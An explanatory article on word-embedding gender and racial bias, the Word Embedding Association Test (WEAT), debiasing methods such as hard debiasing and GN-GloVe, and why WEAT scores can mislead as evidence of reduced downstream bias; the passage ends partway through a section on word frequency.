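# Evaluating embedding debiasing: whether WEAT scores reflect downstream bias, and how they can be gamed

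## Word embeddings, their biases, and how they are debiased

A word embedding represents each word as a vector, a list of typically 50 to 1,000 numbers, so that a program can compare words by arithmetic. Developers have used embeddings as ready-made input for web search, CV parsing, sentiment analysis and many other language tasks. An algorithm learns the numbers from a large body of text, called a corpus, and stereotypes in the text end up in the vectors along with the words' meanings. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues found in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) that in a popular embedding trained on Google News articles, "nurse" and "receptionist" are among the occupations closest to "she", and "philosopher" and "captain" are among those closest to "he".

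Researchers have since proposed many ways to remove such stereotypes, a practice they call debiasing. To show that a method works, they often report its score on the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which measures how close groups of word vectors are to each other.

Most of this work concerns static embeddings, which give each word one vector. The best known are word2vec, GloVe and fastText. Language models such as BERT have largely replaced them. These models compute contextual embeddings, so "mouse" gets one vector in a sentence about cheese and another in a sentence about computers.

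### How an algorithm learns word vectors

Words with similar neighbours tend to have similar meanings. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) illustrates this with the word "ongchoi". Someone who has seen it only near "garlic", "rice" and "salty", words that also appear near "spinach" and "chard", will guess that it is a leafy green. Embedding algorithms use the same regularity.

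Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, introduced the algorithms behind the word2vec software. Later that year Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, gave one of them, skip-gram, a cheaper training procedure. Skip-gram starts from random vectors and goes through the corpus word by word. Suppose it has reached "apricot" in "a tablespoon of apricot jam". It treats "apricot" and "jam" as a real pair, and draws a few words at random from the vocabulary, say "Tolstoy" and "matrix", as false partners. The model's estimate of the probability that a word c really occurs near a word w is

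P = 1 / (1 + exp(−c · w))

where c · w is the dot product: multiply the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and add up the results. The algorithm then shifts the vectors slightly so that P rises for "jam" and falls for the random words. After enough of these steps, words that keep the same company end up in the same region of the space.

Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, started from counts over the whole corpus. Their argument was that ratios of co-occurrence carry meaning. In a corpus of six billion words, "solid" is 8.9 times as likely to occur near "ice" as near "steam", while "gas" is about 12 times less likely. For "water" and "fashion", which do not separate ice from steam, the ratio is close to one. To make differences between vectors encode such ratios, GloVe minimises the following sum over all word pairs:

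Σ f(X) · (w · c + b + b′ − log X)²

Here X is the number of times the two words occur near each other, w and c are their vectors, and b and b′ are correction terms, one for each word. The weight f keeps rare pairs from counting too much and caps the influence of very common ones.

FastText is an extension of skip-gram that Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues (2016) described in *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information*. It learns vectors for whole words and for the strings of three to six characters within them, such as "whe", "her" and "ere" in "where". A word's vector is the sum of the vectors of its parts, so even a word that never occurred in training gets a vector.

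Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst explain in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019) that skip-gram and GloVe both amount to compressing a table of co-occurrence statistics. If occupations appear near gendered words in a corpus, their vectors will reflect it. But a word's vector depends on all the contexts in which it occurs, not just on how often it is paired with a particular word. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", since writers tend not to state what readers would assume, yet the vector for "nurse" is closer to the female words.

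### Cosine similarity

The standard measure of closeness between two word vectors is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

where |v| is the length of v. The value is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Dividing by the lengths matters because frequent words tend to have longer vectors, and a raw dot product would make them look similar to everything.

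Jurafsky and Martin work through an example with plain Wikipedia counts in place of learned vectors. Two of their columns are enough to draw it on paper:

| Word | Times near "pie" | Times near "computer" |
|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 2 |
| digital | 5 | 1,670 |
| information | 5 | 3,325 |

With "pie" on the horizontal axis and "computer" on the vertical, the arrow for "cherry" is almost horizontal, and the arrows for "digital" and "information" are almost vertical. The cosine of "digital" and "information" is (5 × 5 + 1,670 × 3,325) divided by the product of the two lengths, which rounds to 1.00. For "cherry" and "information" it is 0.006. The arrow for "information" is twice as long as the one for "digital", but length doesn't affect the cosine. The calculation is the same in a learned embedding, but there are hundreds of coordinates, which can be negative, and no single coordinate has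 a readable meaning.

Differences between vectors are also informative. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a point near "queen". When Bolukbasi and colleagues applied the same arithmetic to "computer programmer", they got "homemaker". Such analogies are vivid but somewhat fragile evidence, because the word nearest the computed point is usually one of the three input words or a variant of it, and the search has to exclude those explicitly.

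### What "bias" can mean

In the narrowest sense, bias is an association in the vectors, such as "programmer" having a higher cosine similarity with male words than with female ones. Such an association need not be objectionable, since "queen" should lie closer to "woman" than to "man". Ethayarajh and colleagues use a formal definition that counts a word as biased if its co-occurrence statistics with "male" and "female" differ. This covers "queen" as well as "nurse", so someone has to decide which associations are stereotypes.

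Associations can also be indirect. "Receptionist" lies much closer to "softball" than to "football", although none of the three words is gendered by definition. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" to gender. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) are more concerned about such links than about closeness to "he" or "she". A CV classifier could learn to favour men from stereotyped cues without using an explicitly gendered word.

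A second sense is harmful portrayal. Jurafsky and Martin call it representational harm when a system demeans or ignores a social group. Their example comes from Caliskan and colleagues, who devised WEAT and found that, in GloVe vectors, African-American names had higher cosines with unpleasant words and European-American names had higher cosines with pleasant ones. One can object that nobody reads vectors, and that the harm begins when a product shows people something built on them.

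Bias can also mean that a system treats people unequally, for example by allocating jobs or credit unfairly. The textbook's term for this is allocational harm. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine a search for a computer science PhD student at a university where the students' web pages are nearly identical. If the search engine uses an embedding in which computing terms are closer to male names, it will rank John's page above Mary's.

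Evidence of bias in one of these senses does not necessarily show bias in another. An embedding may contain an association that a given system never uses, and a system may treat groups unequally because of its own training data, regardless of the embedding. An evaluator therefore has to check which kind of bias a claimed reduction refers to. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, report that their method reduces bias by 35%. This is the drop in how far occupation words extend along the line from "he" to "she", which fell from 0.080 to 0.052 on average. It measures associations in the embedding and does not show whether hiring or search became less biased.

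### Four ways to change the bias in an embedding

Hard debiasing, the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues, edits a trained embedding in which every vector has length 1. It first estimates a gender direction from the difference vectors of ten word pairs, such as she–he, woman–man and daughter–son. These differences are not parallel, partly because words have other senses (one can "man" a station), so the method takes their first principal component, g, the single direction that accounts for most of their variation.

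The next step, neutralising, removes the part of a word's vector that lies along g and rescales what is left:

new w = (w − (w · g) g) / |w − (w · g) g|

This applies only to words that ought to be gender-neutral. A trained classifier extended a list of 218 gender-specific words, chosen using dictionary definitions, to 6,449, and the rest of the three-million-word vocabulary was treated as neutral. Finally, equalising makes listed pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" identical except for gender. If ν is the average of the two vectors with its gender part removed, the new vectors are ν + √(1 − |ν|²) g and ν − √(1 − |ν|²) g.

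In an invented two-dimensional embedding, the first dimension is the gender direction, with female positive. "Babysit" is at (0.6, 0.8), "grandmother" at (0.8, 0.6) and "grandfather" at (−0.28, 0.96). The cosine of "babysit" is 0.96 with "grandmother" and 0.60 with "grandfather". Neutralising moves "babysit" to (0, 1). Equalising moves "grandmother" to (0.63, 0.78) and "grandfather" to (−0.63, 0.78), so "babysit" now has a cosine of 0.78 with both. In a real embedding of 300 dimensions, neutralising only rescales the other 299, which matters when looking for remaining bias. Equalising also erases legitimate differences between words. For example, one can "grandfather" a regulation but not "grandmother" it.

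Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that this kind of projection can be equivalent to training on an unbiased corpus, but under conditions that hard debiasing does not meet. The vectors must reproduce the co-occurrence statistics without error and must not be rescaled to length 1 beforehand, and the projection must remove every direction that the pair differences span, not just the principal one. Even then, the guarantee covers only the listed pairs, so removing the difference between "man" and "woman" does not extend it to "policeman" and "policewoman".

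Zhao and colleagues had practical objections to hard debiasing. If the classifier mislabels a word, the error carries through to the embedding, and some fields, such as medicine, need the gender information that the method deletes. Their gender-neutral GloVe (GN-GloVe) trains new vectors and reserves the last coordinate for gender. It adds two terms to the GloVe cost:

cost = GloVe cost − 0.8 · |Σ g(male) − Σ g(female)| + 0.8 · Σ (v · a(neutral))²

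In this formula g is a word's last coordinate, a is the rest of its vector, and v is a gender direction that the algorithm re-estimates at the start of each pass through the data. The first added term pushes words like "waiter" and "waitress" apart in the last coordinate. The second penalises neutral words for any component of a along v. A user who wants no gender information then drops the last coordinate. Because the method works during training, it cannot repair vectors that have already been trained, as *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?* (2020) points out.

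Another approach is to balance the text before training, which changes the word co-occurrences but not the learning algorithm. Lu and colleagues swapped gendered words such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father" throughout a corpus; Hall Maudslay and colleagues made each swap with probability one half and added a way of matching first names, according to *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?*. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) instead removed some sentences that fit a stereotype, such as "She was a talented housekeeper", to reduce their number relative to sentences that contradict it, such as "He was a talented housekeeper". This removed less than five percent of the data.

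Attract-Repel, by contrast, works on finished vectors. Mrkšić, Vulić and colleagues (2017), in *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints*, designed it to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. It processes listed pairs in small batches. For a pair x and y that should attract, it finds the other vector t in the batch that is most similar to x, and charges a penalty of

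max(0, δ + x · t − x · y)

so the penalty disappears only once x is closer to y than to its nearest rival by the margin δ. It does the same for y. Pairs that should repel get the mirror image of this rule, and a further term penalises every vector for straying from its original position. To reduce gender bias, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues listed "she" and "housekeeper" as a pair to repel, and "she" and "analyst" as a pair to attract.

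They also ran both the text balancing and Attract-Repel in reverse, which strengthens the stereotypes. This overbiasing gives experimenters embeddings with more bias as well as less, so they can compare measures over a wider range of bias, though it has no use in a product.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic measures

Intrinsic measures of bias use only the word vectors. WEAT, for example, compares the cosines between lists of words. Another intrinsic measure is the average absolute cosine between neutral words and the gender direction, which Bolukbasi and colleagues found to be 0.08 for 327 occupations. Extrinsic, or downstream, measures test a system that uses the embedding, for example by comparing a hate speech detector's errors across groups on test data.

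Zhao and colleagues measured bias both in the embeddings and in a downstream task, coreference resolution, in which a system works out whom a pronoun refers to. With ordinary GloVe vectors, the system's F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) was 30.2 points higher when the pronoun matched the occupation's stereotype than when it did not. The gap was 20.5 points with GN-GloVe and 15.7 with hard-debiased GloVe. The intrinsic measure ranks the three embeddings in the same order, with average projections of 0.080, 0.052 and 0.019. This is encouraging, but three embeddings on one task are little evidence for a general rule.

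Claims about debiasing have often depended on the assumption that a lower bias score on the vectors means a fairer system. Bolukbasi and colleagues wrote that applications could use their embeddings "without amplifying gender bias", but they supported this with tests of the vectors themselves. Crowd workers judged 6% of the top 150 generated analogies to be stereotyped, down from 19% before debiasing, and scores on standard tests of embedding quality barely changed. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues counted 34 conference papers since January 2020 that used WEAT or its sentence-level variant, and knew of no earlier research confirming the assumption.

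## Computing a WEAT score and reading it

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017), introduced WEAT to find out whether ordinary text contains the associations that psychologists had measured in people. They modelled it on a psychological test and took their word lists from earlier psychology studies.

### The Implicit Association Test

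Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz published the Implicit Association Test (IAT) in 1998. A participant sees one word at a time and sorts it with one of two keys. In one block, flowers and pleasant words share a key, while insects and unpleasant words share the other. Another block pairs flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones. Caliskan and Lewis, in *Social biases in word embeddings and their relation to human cognition*, explain that people tend to respond faster when the words sharing a key fit together, and psychologists take this as evidence of a mental association. They express its strength as an effect size, Cohen's d, which is the difference between the mean reaction times in the two blocks (after a log transformation) divided by their standard deviation. With 32 participants, Greenwald and colleagues obtained a d of 1.35 for flowers and insects.

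WEAT uses cosine similarity in place of reaction time. It takes two lists of target words, such as flowers and insects, and two lists of attribute words, such as pleasant and unpleasant ones. It uses lists because most words have several meanings, so comparing just two words is noisy.

### The formulas

The calculation starts with one target word at a time. For a word w and attribute lists A and B, the association is

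s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

In a schematic example by Caliskan and Lewis, "home" has similarities of 0.17, 0.20 and 0.25 with three male words and 0.70, 0.78 and 0.80 with three female words. The means are 0.21 and 0.76, so s is −0.55 and "home" is closer to the female words. Differences in real embeddings are usually much smaller.

The test statistic compares the two target lists, X and Y:

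S(X, Y, A, B) = sum of s(x, A, B) over X − sum of s(y, A, B) over Y

The effect size uses means instead of sums and divides by the standard deviation of s over all the target words together:

d = [mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y] / standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over X and Y

The p-value comes from a permutation test. Pool the target words, split them into two lists of equal size in every possible way, and compute S for each split:

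p = share of splits (Xi, Yi) for which S(Xi, Yi, A, B) > S(X, Y, A, B)

Caliskan and colleagues write that the permutation test shuffles the attribute words, but their formula shuffles the target words. *Global Voices, Local Biases* (Mukherjee, Raj and colleagues, 2023) also shuffles the target words. It extends WEAT to 24 languages and replaces the sums in S with means, because translation can make one list in a pair longer than the other.

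The order of the lists determines the sign of d. If X is science, Y is arts, A is male and B is female, a positive d means that science words are closer to the male words, relative to the female words, than arts words are. A negative d means the reverse. Since the p-value is one-sided, Mukherjee and colleagues read a negative d with a p above 0.95 as a significant association in the opposite direction. This matters after debiasing because a method can overcorrect and reverse a stereotype.

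### A worked example

Suppose an embedding gives these invented associations for four science words and four arts words, with male words as A and female words as B:

| Science words (X) | s | Arts words (Y) | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| physics | 0.08 | poetry | 0.03 |
| chemistry | 0.06 | dance | 0.01 |
| experiment | 0.04 | novel | −0.01 |
| astronomy | 0.02 | drama | −0.03 |

The science words have a mean of 0.05 and the arts words a mean of 0, so the means differ by 0.05. The standard deviation of all eight values is 0.0335. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives d = 1.49.

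For the p-value, S is 0.20 − 0 = 0.20. There are 70 ways to split eight words into two labelled lists of four. Only one gives a larger S. It swaps "astronomy" and "poetry", which raises the first sum to 0.21 and lowers the second to −0.01, for an S of 0.22. So p is 1/70, or 0.014. A program that counts ties will report 2/70, or 0.029, because the original split ties with itself.

Scores can also differ because of how the standard deviation is computed. The figure of 0.0335 is the population standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by eight. The sample version divides by seven and gives d = 1.39. The published formula does not specify which to use. With eight words in each list (16 in total), the choice changes d by only about 3%, but scores from before and after debiasing should use the same version.

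Longer lists make it impractical to check every split. Two lists of eight words allow 12,870 splits, and two lists of 25 allow about 126 trillion, so software usually draws a random sample. R-universe's *Replication Replication* independently recalculates the published tests in the programming language R, using 1,000 random splits. Its two runs of one test give the same d but p-values of 0.004 and 0.001. Each target list in that test has only six words, so checking all 924 splits would have taken less work and given an exact p-value. A p-value of 0 from this program means that none of the 1,000 sampled splits exceeded the observed one.

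### The ten tests

Caliskan and colleagues ran ten tests on GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion tokens (roughly, words) of web text. They then repeated them on word2vec vectors trained on Google News. Where an IAT existed, its result stands beside theirs:

| Test | Target words | Attribute words | d, people (IAT) | d, GloVe | d, word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 | 1.54 |
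| 2 | Musical instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| 3 | European-American, African-American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| 4 | The same groups, names from a hiring study | Pleasant, unpleasant | – | 1.50 | 1.24 |
| 5 | Names as in test 4 | Pleasant, unpleasant (shorter lists) | – | 1.28 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Male, female names | Career, family | 0.72 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
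| 7 | Maths, arts | Male, female terms | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| 8 | Science, arts | Male, female terms | 1.47 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| 9 | Mental, physical disease | Temporary, permanent | 1.01 | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| 10 | Young, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 | −0.08 |

All ten GloVe results went in the expected direction, with p-values of 0.018 or less. Tests 1 and 2 checked that the method works, using associations that nobody finds objectionable. Later papers on gender debiasing use tests 6, 7 and 8 most often.

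The names in tests 4 and 5 come from an experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés, identical except for the name. Candidates with European-American names were 50% more likely to be offered an interview. These names also lie closer to pleasant words in the embedding, which fits the hypothesis that implicit bias influenced the employers, but the embedding cannot show what the employers were thinking.

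With word2vec, nine of the ten tests were again significant. Test 10 was not, which Caliskan and colleagues attributed to its short lists and to the rarity of its names in the smaller news corpus. Test 3 remained significant, although its d fell from 1.41 to 0.58.

Caliskan and colleagues warn against comparing effect sizes in the human column with those in the others, so the table does not show that web text links men with careers more than twice as strongly as people do. The IAT's standard deviation reflects variation in people's reaction times, whereas WEAT's reflects variation between words. An embedding blends the writing of everyone who contributed to the corpus, so it cannot show how individuals differ. WEAT reproduced the direction of each association but not the order of the effect sizes. Across the eight tests that have a human result, the rank correlation between the IAT and GloVe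 columns is about zero.

### The comparison with occupation statistics

The same paper includes a second method, the Word Embedding Factual Association Test (WEFAT), which gives each word its own score and compares it with a fact about the world. The score is s(w, A, B) divided by the standard deviation of the word's cosines with all the attribute words. Caliskan and colleagues scored 50 occupations, using female and male terms as the attribute words, and found a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in US labour statistics for 2015. For 50 first names that both men and women use, the scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the percentage of people with each name who were women in the 1990 census.

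Because the vectors represent single words, the occupation test used single-word names, such as "engineer" for "chemical engineer", and left out occupations without a suitable one. Still, a correlation of 0.90 is strong evidence that these associations are not an accident of the algorithm.

An association that WEAT measures as bias can also be accurate. An embedding that associates "nurse" with women, for example, reflects who works as a nurse in the United States. In a 2016 draft of the paper, Caliskan and colleagues point out that this information would do harm in a program that judges job applicants, but would be useful to a historian whose program infers from old job advertisements whether men or women did the work.

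### What d and p do and do not say

The effect size, d, measures how far apart two lists are relative to the spread of the words in them, so it does not measure the absolute size of the associations. If a debiasing method removed nine tenths of every association in the worked example, the means would differ by 0.005 and the standard deviation would be 0.00335, so d would still be 1.49. The p-value would also remain 0.014 because the ordering of the splits would not change, and the method would appear to have done nothing.

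Something similar happens in the published tests, where flowers and insects have a d of 1.50 and so do the names from the hiring study. Dividing R-universe's test statistics by the lengths of the lists gives the differences in means, which are 0.090 for flowers and insects and 0.045 for the names. The names differ half as much in cosine, but their associations also vary half as much, so d is the same. Reporting the difference in means next to d distinguishes the two cases.

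The usual labels for Cohen's d (0.2 small, 0.5 medium, 0.8 large) are of little help in reading a WEAT score. Cohen's d ordinarily divides by the variation within each group, but WEAT divides by the variation over all target words, which includes the difference between the lists, so a wider gap enlarges the denominator too. In this respect WEAT's d is closer to the D score, a later IAT measure that also takes the standard deviation over all conditions. In the worked example, the ordinary formula (with sample standard deviations) would give 1.94. With two lists of equal length, WEAT's d cannot exceed 2, and it reaches 2 only when all the words within each list have the same association. The 1.81 for male and female names is close to that maximum.

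A d of zero means that the two lists have the same average association, but individual words can still have strong associations. Suppose that the science words had associations of 0.08, 0.06, −0.06 and −0.08, and the arts words had the same four values. Every word would lean clearly towards one gender, but d would be zero. It would also be zero if all the words leaned male and the two lists had the same average. The score doesn't cover words outside the lists, so "nurse" could still be close to "she" even if d is zero for science and arts.

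The documentation of a software package for auditing bias, Responsibly's *Analysis of Word Embedding Bias Metrics*, gives a geometric reason for this. If all vectors have length 1 and both attribute lists contain N words, then

S = (1/N) × (sum of X vectors − sum of Y vectors) · (sum of A vectors − sum of B vectors)

So the statistic compares only two directions, one from arts to science and the other from female to male. It is zero when they are at right angles, wherever the individual words lie. Swapping the targets and attributes leaves the difference in means unchanged but can change d, because the standard deviation is then computed over different words.

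The p-value is the proportion of random divisions of the target words into two lists that would produce a larger difference than the actual lists do. A small p-value suggests that the division into science and arts matters for these words in this embedding. It is not the probability that the embedding is unbiased, and it does not show whether the result would hold for other words or for an embedding retrained on the same text. With short lists, a large p-value is weak evidence of anything. A change from p = 0.01 before debiasing to p = 0.20 afterwards does not establish a reduction, because neither p-value tests the difference between the two scores.

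### How a descriptive test became a yardstick

In 2017, Caliskan and colleagues proposed uses for WEAT that were mostly in psychology. Researchers could test for a suspected association in a corpus before recruiting participants, or compare the writing of different groups. They might even study people who have died and cannot take an IAT.

The 2016 draft viewed the debiasing of embeddings "with skepticism". It argued that an embedding is comparable to perception, and that editing it gives a system a less complete picture of the world without teaching it how to act. It predicted that prejudice would return through proxies, and pointed out that ideas of what counts as prejudice change over time and differ between cultures. It favoured systems that keep the knowledge and follow explicit rules about using it. But it also suggested using the new tests to find training corpora with as little prejudice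 as possible, which already treats the score as something to minimise.

Others soon applied the idea to edited embeddings. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) presents an algorithm that generates association tests automatically, and proposes that finding no biases is evidence of their absence. The paper tries this on the hard-debiased embedding of Bolukbasi and colleagues. Such a broad search is better evidence than one test with fixed word lists, although it too can miss associations it was not built to find. *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* (2019), which proposes its own debiasing methods, says that the closer the WEAT statistic is to zero, the less bias there is. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) calls WEAT arguably the most popular benchmark for bias in embeddings and reads a larger effect size as a more biased embedding.

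Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues describe this change as a "somewhat muddy logical journey" from an indicator of bias to a predictor of it. There was a practical reason for the change. Hard debiasing removes the gender direction from neutral words, so measuring how far they extend along it afterward does little more than confirm that the program ran. WEAT looks like a more independent test. Responsibly's documentation notes that hard debiasing of word2vec does not eliminate the WEAT score, and offers the hypothesis that WEAT captures bias "in a more profound sense".

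WEAT only has to detect an association to show that a corpus contains it, but evaluating debiasing requires more of the score. Ranking two embeddings requires a larger d to mean a stronger association, which is not guaranteed because the denominator of d can change between embeddings. Concluding that a method removed a stereotype also requires assuming that the listed words represent all the others that carry it. Nobody who wrote the web pages behind the GloVe vectors was trying to lower a WEAT score, but the developer of a debiasing method may be, possibly using the same words as the test.

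A claim about a finished product also requires that the system use the association that WEAT measures. Caliskan and colleagues' draft describes an imaginary program designed to use it. The program rates a film review by adding up how close each word is to positive and negative words. Because European-American names are closer to the positive words, replacing an actor's European-American name with an African-American one lowers the rating. Reducing the association would directly reduce this unfairness, but that may not be true for a classifier that learns its own weights.

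The draft also examines how Google Translate chose between "he" and "she" when translating sentences about 50 occupations from languages with gender-neutral pronouns. The gender association of each occupation's vector predicted the choice almost perfectly, which shows that embeddings and a working product can contain the same stereotypes. But this compares different occupations within one translation system. To support using WEAT as a measure of downstream bias, one would have to compare systems built on different embeddings and find that systems whose embeddings have lower scores translate more fairly.

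### The case for the original use

Many of these objections are much weaker when WEAT is used to describe text. Its defenders can point to evidence from outside the embedding, such as the eight replicated IATs and the occupation statistics. R-universe also reproduced all ten GloVe effect sizes to within rounding, and found a correlation of 0.86 for first names using Social Security records instead of the census data. Bhatia and Walasek (2023) call WEAT the dominant approach to predicting people's implicit attitudes from language.

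Caliskan and Lewis also see theoretical interest in embedding bias because people may acquire stereotypes partly from the statistics of the language around them, even when no one states the stereotypes outright. If so, embeddings should reflect the same biases as people, and they do. Caliskan and Lewis acknowledge that prejudiced people also produce prejudiced text, so this agreement does not prove that language causes the prejudice. But the direction of causation doesn't matter to a researcher who only wants to know what a body of text associates with women or old age.

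The analogy between WEAT and the IAT has limits. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) argues that WEAT mixes explicit and implicit bias. The IAT times people's reactions to try to measure associations they may not be aware of, but a corpus also contains opinions that writers stated on purpose. It is therefore doubtful that a WEAT score measures implicit attitudes, though it can still be called a measure of associations in text. Caliskan and colleagues' draft cites an experiment in which people's IAT results did not predict how well they cooperated, so the gap between association and behaviour was already a problem for the IAT.

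Caliskan, WEAT's first author, still uses its ten tests as a record of human associations. In *RPAM*, Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026) propose a new measure for language models and check, among other things, whether it finds all ten associations. They keep the effect-size formula but replace the cosines with the probabilities that a model assigns to words. Earlier adaptations such as SEAT and CEAT applied the formula to contextual embeddings. Husse and Spitz (2022), in *Mind Your Bias*, traced some conflicting SEAT results to a coding error that one research team had inherited from another. But *RPAM* says that earlier measures of this kind had shown only a weak relationship with the text that models generate.

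Social scientists still use association tests descriptively. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) lists studies of gender stereotypes in internet English, of changes in Wikipedia, and of social-group stereotypes over 200 years. It also warns that the geometry of an embedding can distort cosines, which would affect a historian's conclusions as much as an engineer's. *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025) uses a version with a single target list to track how strongly Japanese texts associated home, work and politics with women or men. Because such scores are sensitive to the choice of words, the study bootstraps them for each year and domain, repeating the calculation on resampled data.

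## Checking that the score is stable

A WEAT score depends not only on the bias in an embedding but also on the choice of words in the lists, how common those words are, the random initialization used in training, and the overall shape of the vector space. If any of these can change the score as much as a debiasing method does, a lower score is weak evidence that the method reduced bias.

A sensible first step is to reproduce a published score on the unmodified embedding. For young and old people's names in word2vec vectors trained on Google News, Caliskan and colleagues reported a d of −0.08. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* reports 0.72 for the same test and kind of vectors. The difference probably comes from how the two teams prepared the names, such as their capitalisation or handling of missing names, rather than from the formula, because the papers agree to two decimal places on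 tests 1, 2, 6 and 7. Neither value is statistically significant, but anyone who took the "before" score from one paper and computed the "after" score with the other's code would see a change of up to 0.8 that debiasing did not cause.

### Word lists

*Bad Seeds* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2021) uses the term "seeds" for the words that stand for a concept in a bias test. It collects 178 sets of seeds from 18 widely cited papers. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier bias research, and six borrowed them from the social sciences. Some lists contain stereotypes, such as one for domestic work that includes "mom" and one for ugliness that includes "fat" and "chubby". *[Re] Badder Seeds* (van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues, 2022), a reproduction study of *Bad Seeds*, notes that almost all bias measurement relies on such lists, so the problem is hard to avoid.

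To test how much the choice of word list matters, Antoniak and Mimno trained embeddings on Goodreads book reviews and measured how close six published lists of female words were to an average vector for unpleasantness. One list began "woman, girl, she, mother"; another included "nanny" and "socialite". All six lists gave similar results in the embedding trained on romance reviews, but the results varied widely in the one trained on history and biography reviews. They also varied in a pretrained Google News embedding. A list that works well on one corpus may therefore not work on another.

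They also propose a check on whether an embedding separates two word lists at all. The check ranks the whole vocabulary along the direction that is supposed to separate the lists, then compares the lists' average ranks on a scale from 0 to 1. Career and family words scored 0.93. Two lists of names meant to represent Black and White people scored 0.05, so a WEAT on them would measure almost nothing. Both lists contained "Harris" and "Robinson".

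Attribute words matter as much as target words. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, scored 320 professions in the Google News embedding with each of ten gender pairs, such as she–he and woman–man. With one word on each side, the score is WEAT's s. Agreement between the pairs' results on whether each profession leaned male or female, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), was 0.45. Only about a quarter of the professions leaned the same way with all ten pairs. On average, 69% of switches from one pair to another changed a profession's score by at least 0.053, the standard deviation of scores across some 48,000 common words.

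The form of a word had a similar effect. With the pair she–he, "surgeon" leaned male but "surgeons" leaned female. Results for gal–guy hardly agreed with those for the capitalised version (kappa of 0.03), perhaps because "Guy" is also a first name.

These figures somewhat overstate the trouble for a full WEAT. A profession whose score is close to zero can change direction after a tiny shift, and averaging over eight attribute words cancels some of the noise that a single pair lets through. Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021) tested whole lists in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*. They used Cronbach's alpha, which psychologists use to check whether the questions in a questionnaire measure the same thing:

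alpha = t / (t − 1) × (1 − sum of the words' variances / variance of their total)

Here t is the number of target words, and each variance describes how a score changes across 23 gender pairs. Alpha is close to 1 if the words' scores rise and fall together from pair to pair, and close to 0 if they move independently. Most of the six WEAT lists in the study passed the usual threshold of 0.7, though the result depended on the corpus. The maths list was consistent in embeddings trained on the Reddit forum AskScience, but on AskHistorians its alpha was low and varied greatly with the algorithm and scoring formula. Even when alpha is high, some words in a list can be associated with men and others with women, because alpha measures only whether their scores change together.

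Translating WEAT into a language with grammatical gender adds a problem that the English lists do not have. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that in the existing Spanish version, the nouns for maths and science and those for the arts were almost all feminine: *ciencia* (science), *geometría* (geometry), *escultura* (sculpture), *novela* (novel). Words that share a grammatical gender lie closer together in an embedding, whatever they mean. Much of this effect would cancel when WEAT subtracts one list from the other if every noun on both were feminine, but a few masculine nouns on one side prevent this, so d partly measures grammar.

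They repaired the lists by replacing many of the nouns with both the masculine and feminine forms of adjectives, such as *científico* and *científica* (scientific). Other entries had failed for simpler reasons. "Amy" is rare in Spanish-speaking communities and sounds upper class there, an association the English test was not designed to include. "Firearms" had been translated as *arma de fuego*, a three-word phrase that has no vector in a single-word vocabulary.

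An evaluator can check a debiasing claim for these problems without training anything. The first check is to drop each target word in turn and recompute d. In the worked example with eight science and arts words, where d was 1.49, this gives values from 1.42 to 1.68, so no single word is responsible for the result. The second is to repeat the before-and-after comparison with other published lists for the same concept, with singular and plural forms, and with different gender pairs. The evaluator should choose these lists before seeing any scores, because it is easy to find a favourable one afterwards. If the reduction vanishes or changes sign with another reasonable list, the evaluation should stop there, because the finding is about the choice of words rather than the stereotype.

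### Word frequency

Cosine similarity can make an unbiased word look biased when the attribute words differ in frequency. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved this for the simplest case, with one attribute word on each side, x and y. If a target word w has equal co-occurrence statistics with x and y (their definition of unbiased), the embedding reproduces those statistics exactly, and the context vectors are a fixed multiple of the word vectors, then w · x = w · y. Calling this common value c, the association is

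cos(w, x) − cos(w, y) = (c / |w|) × (1/|x| − 1/|y|)

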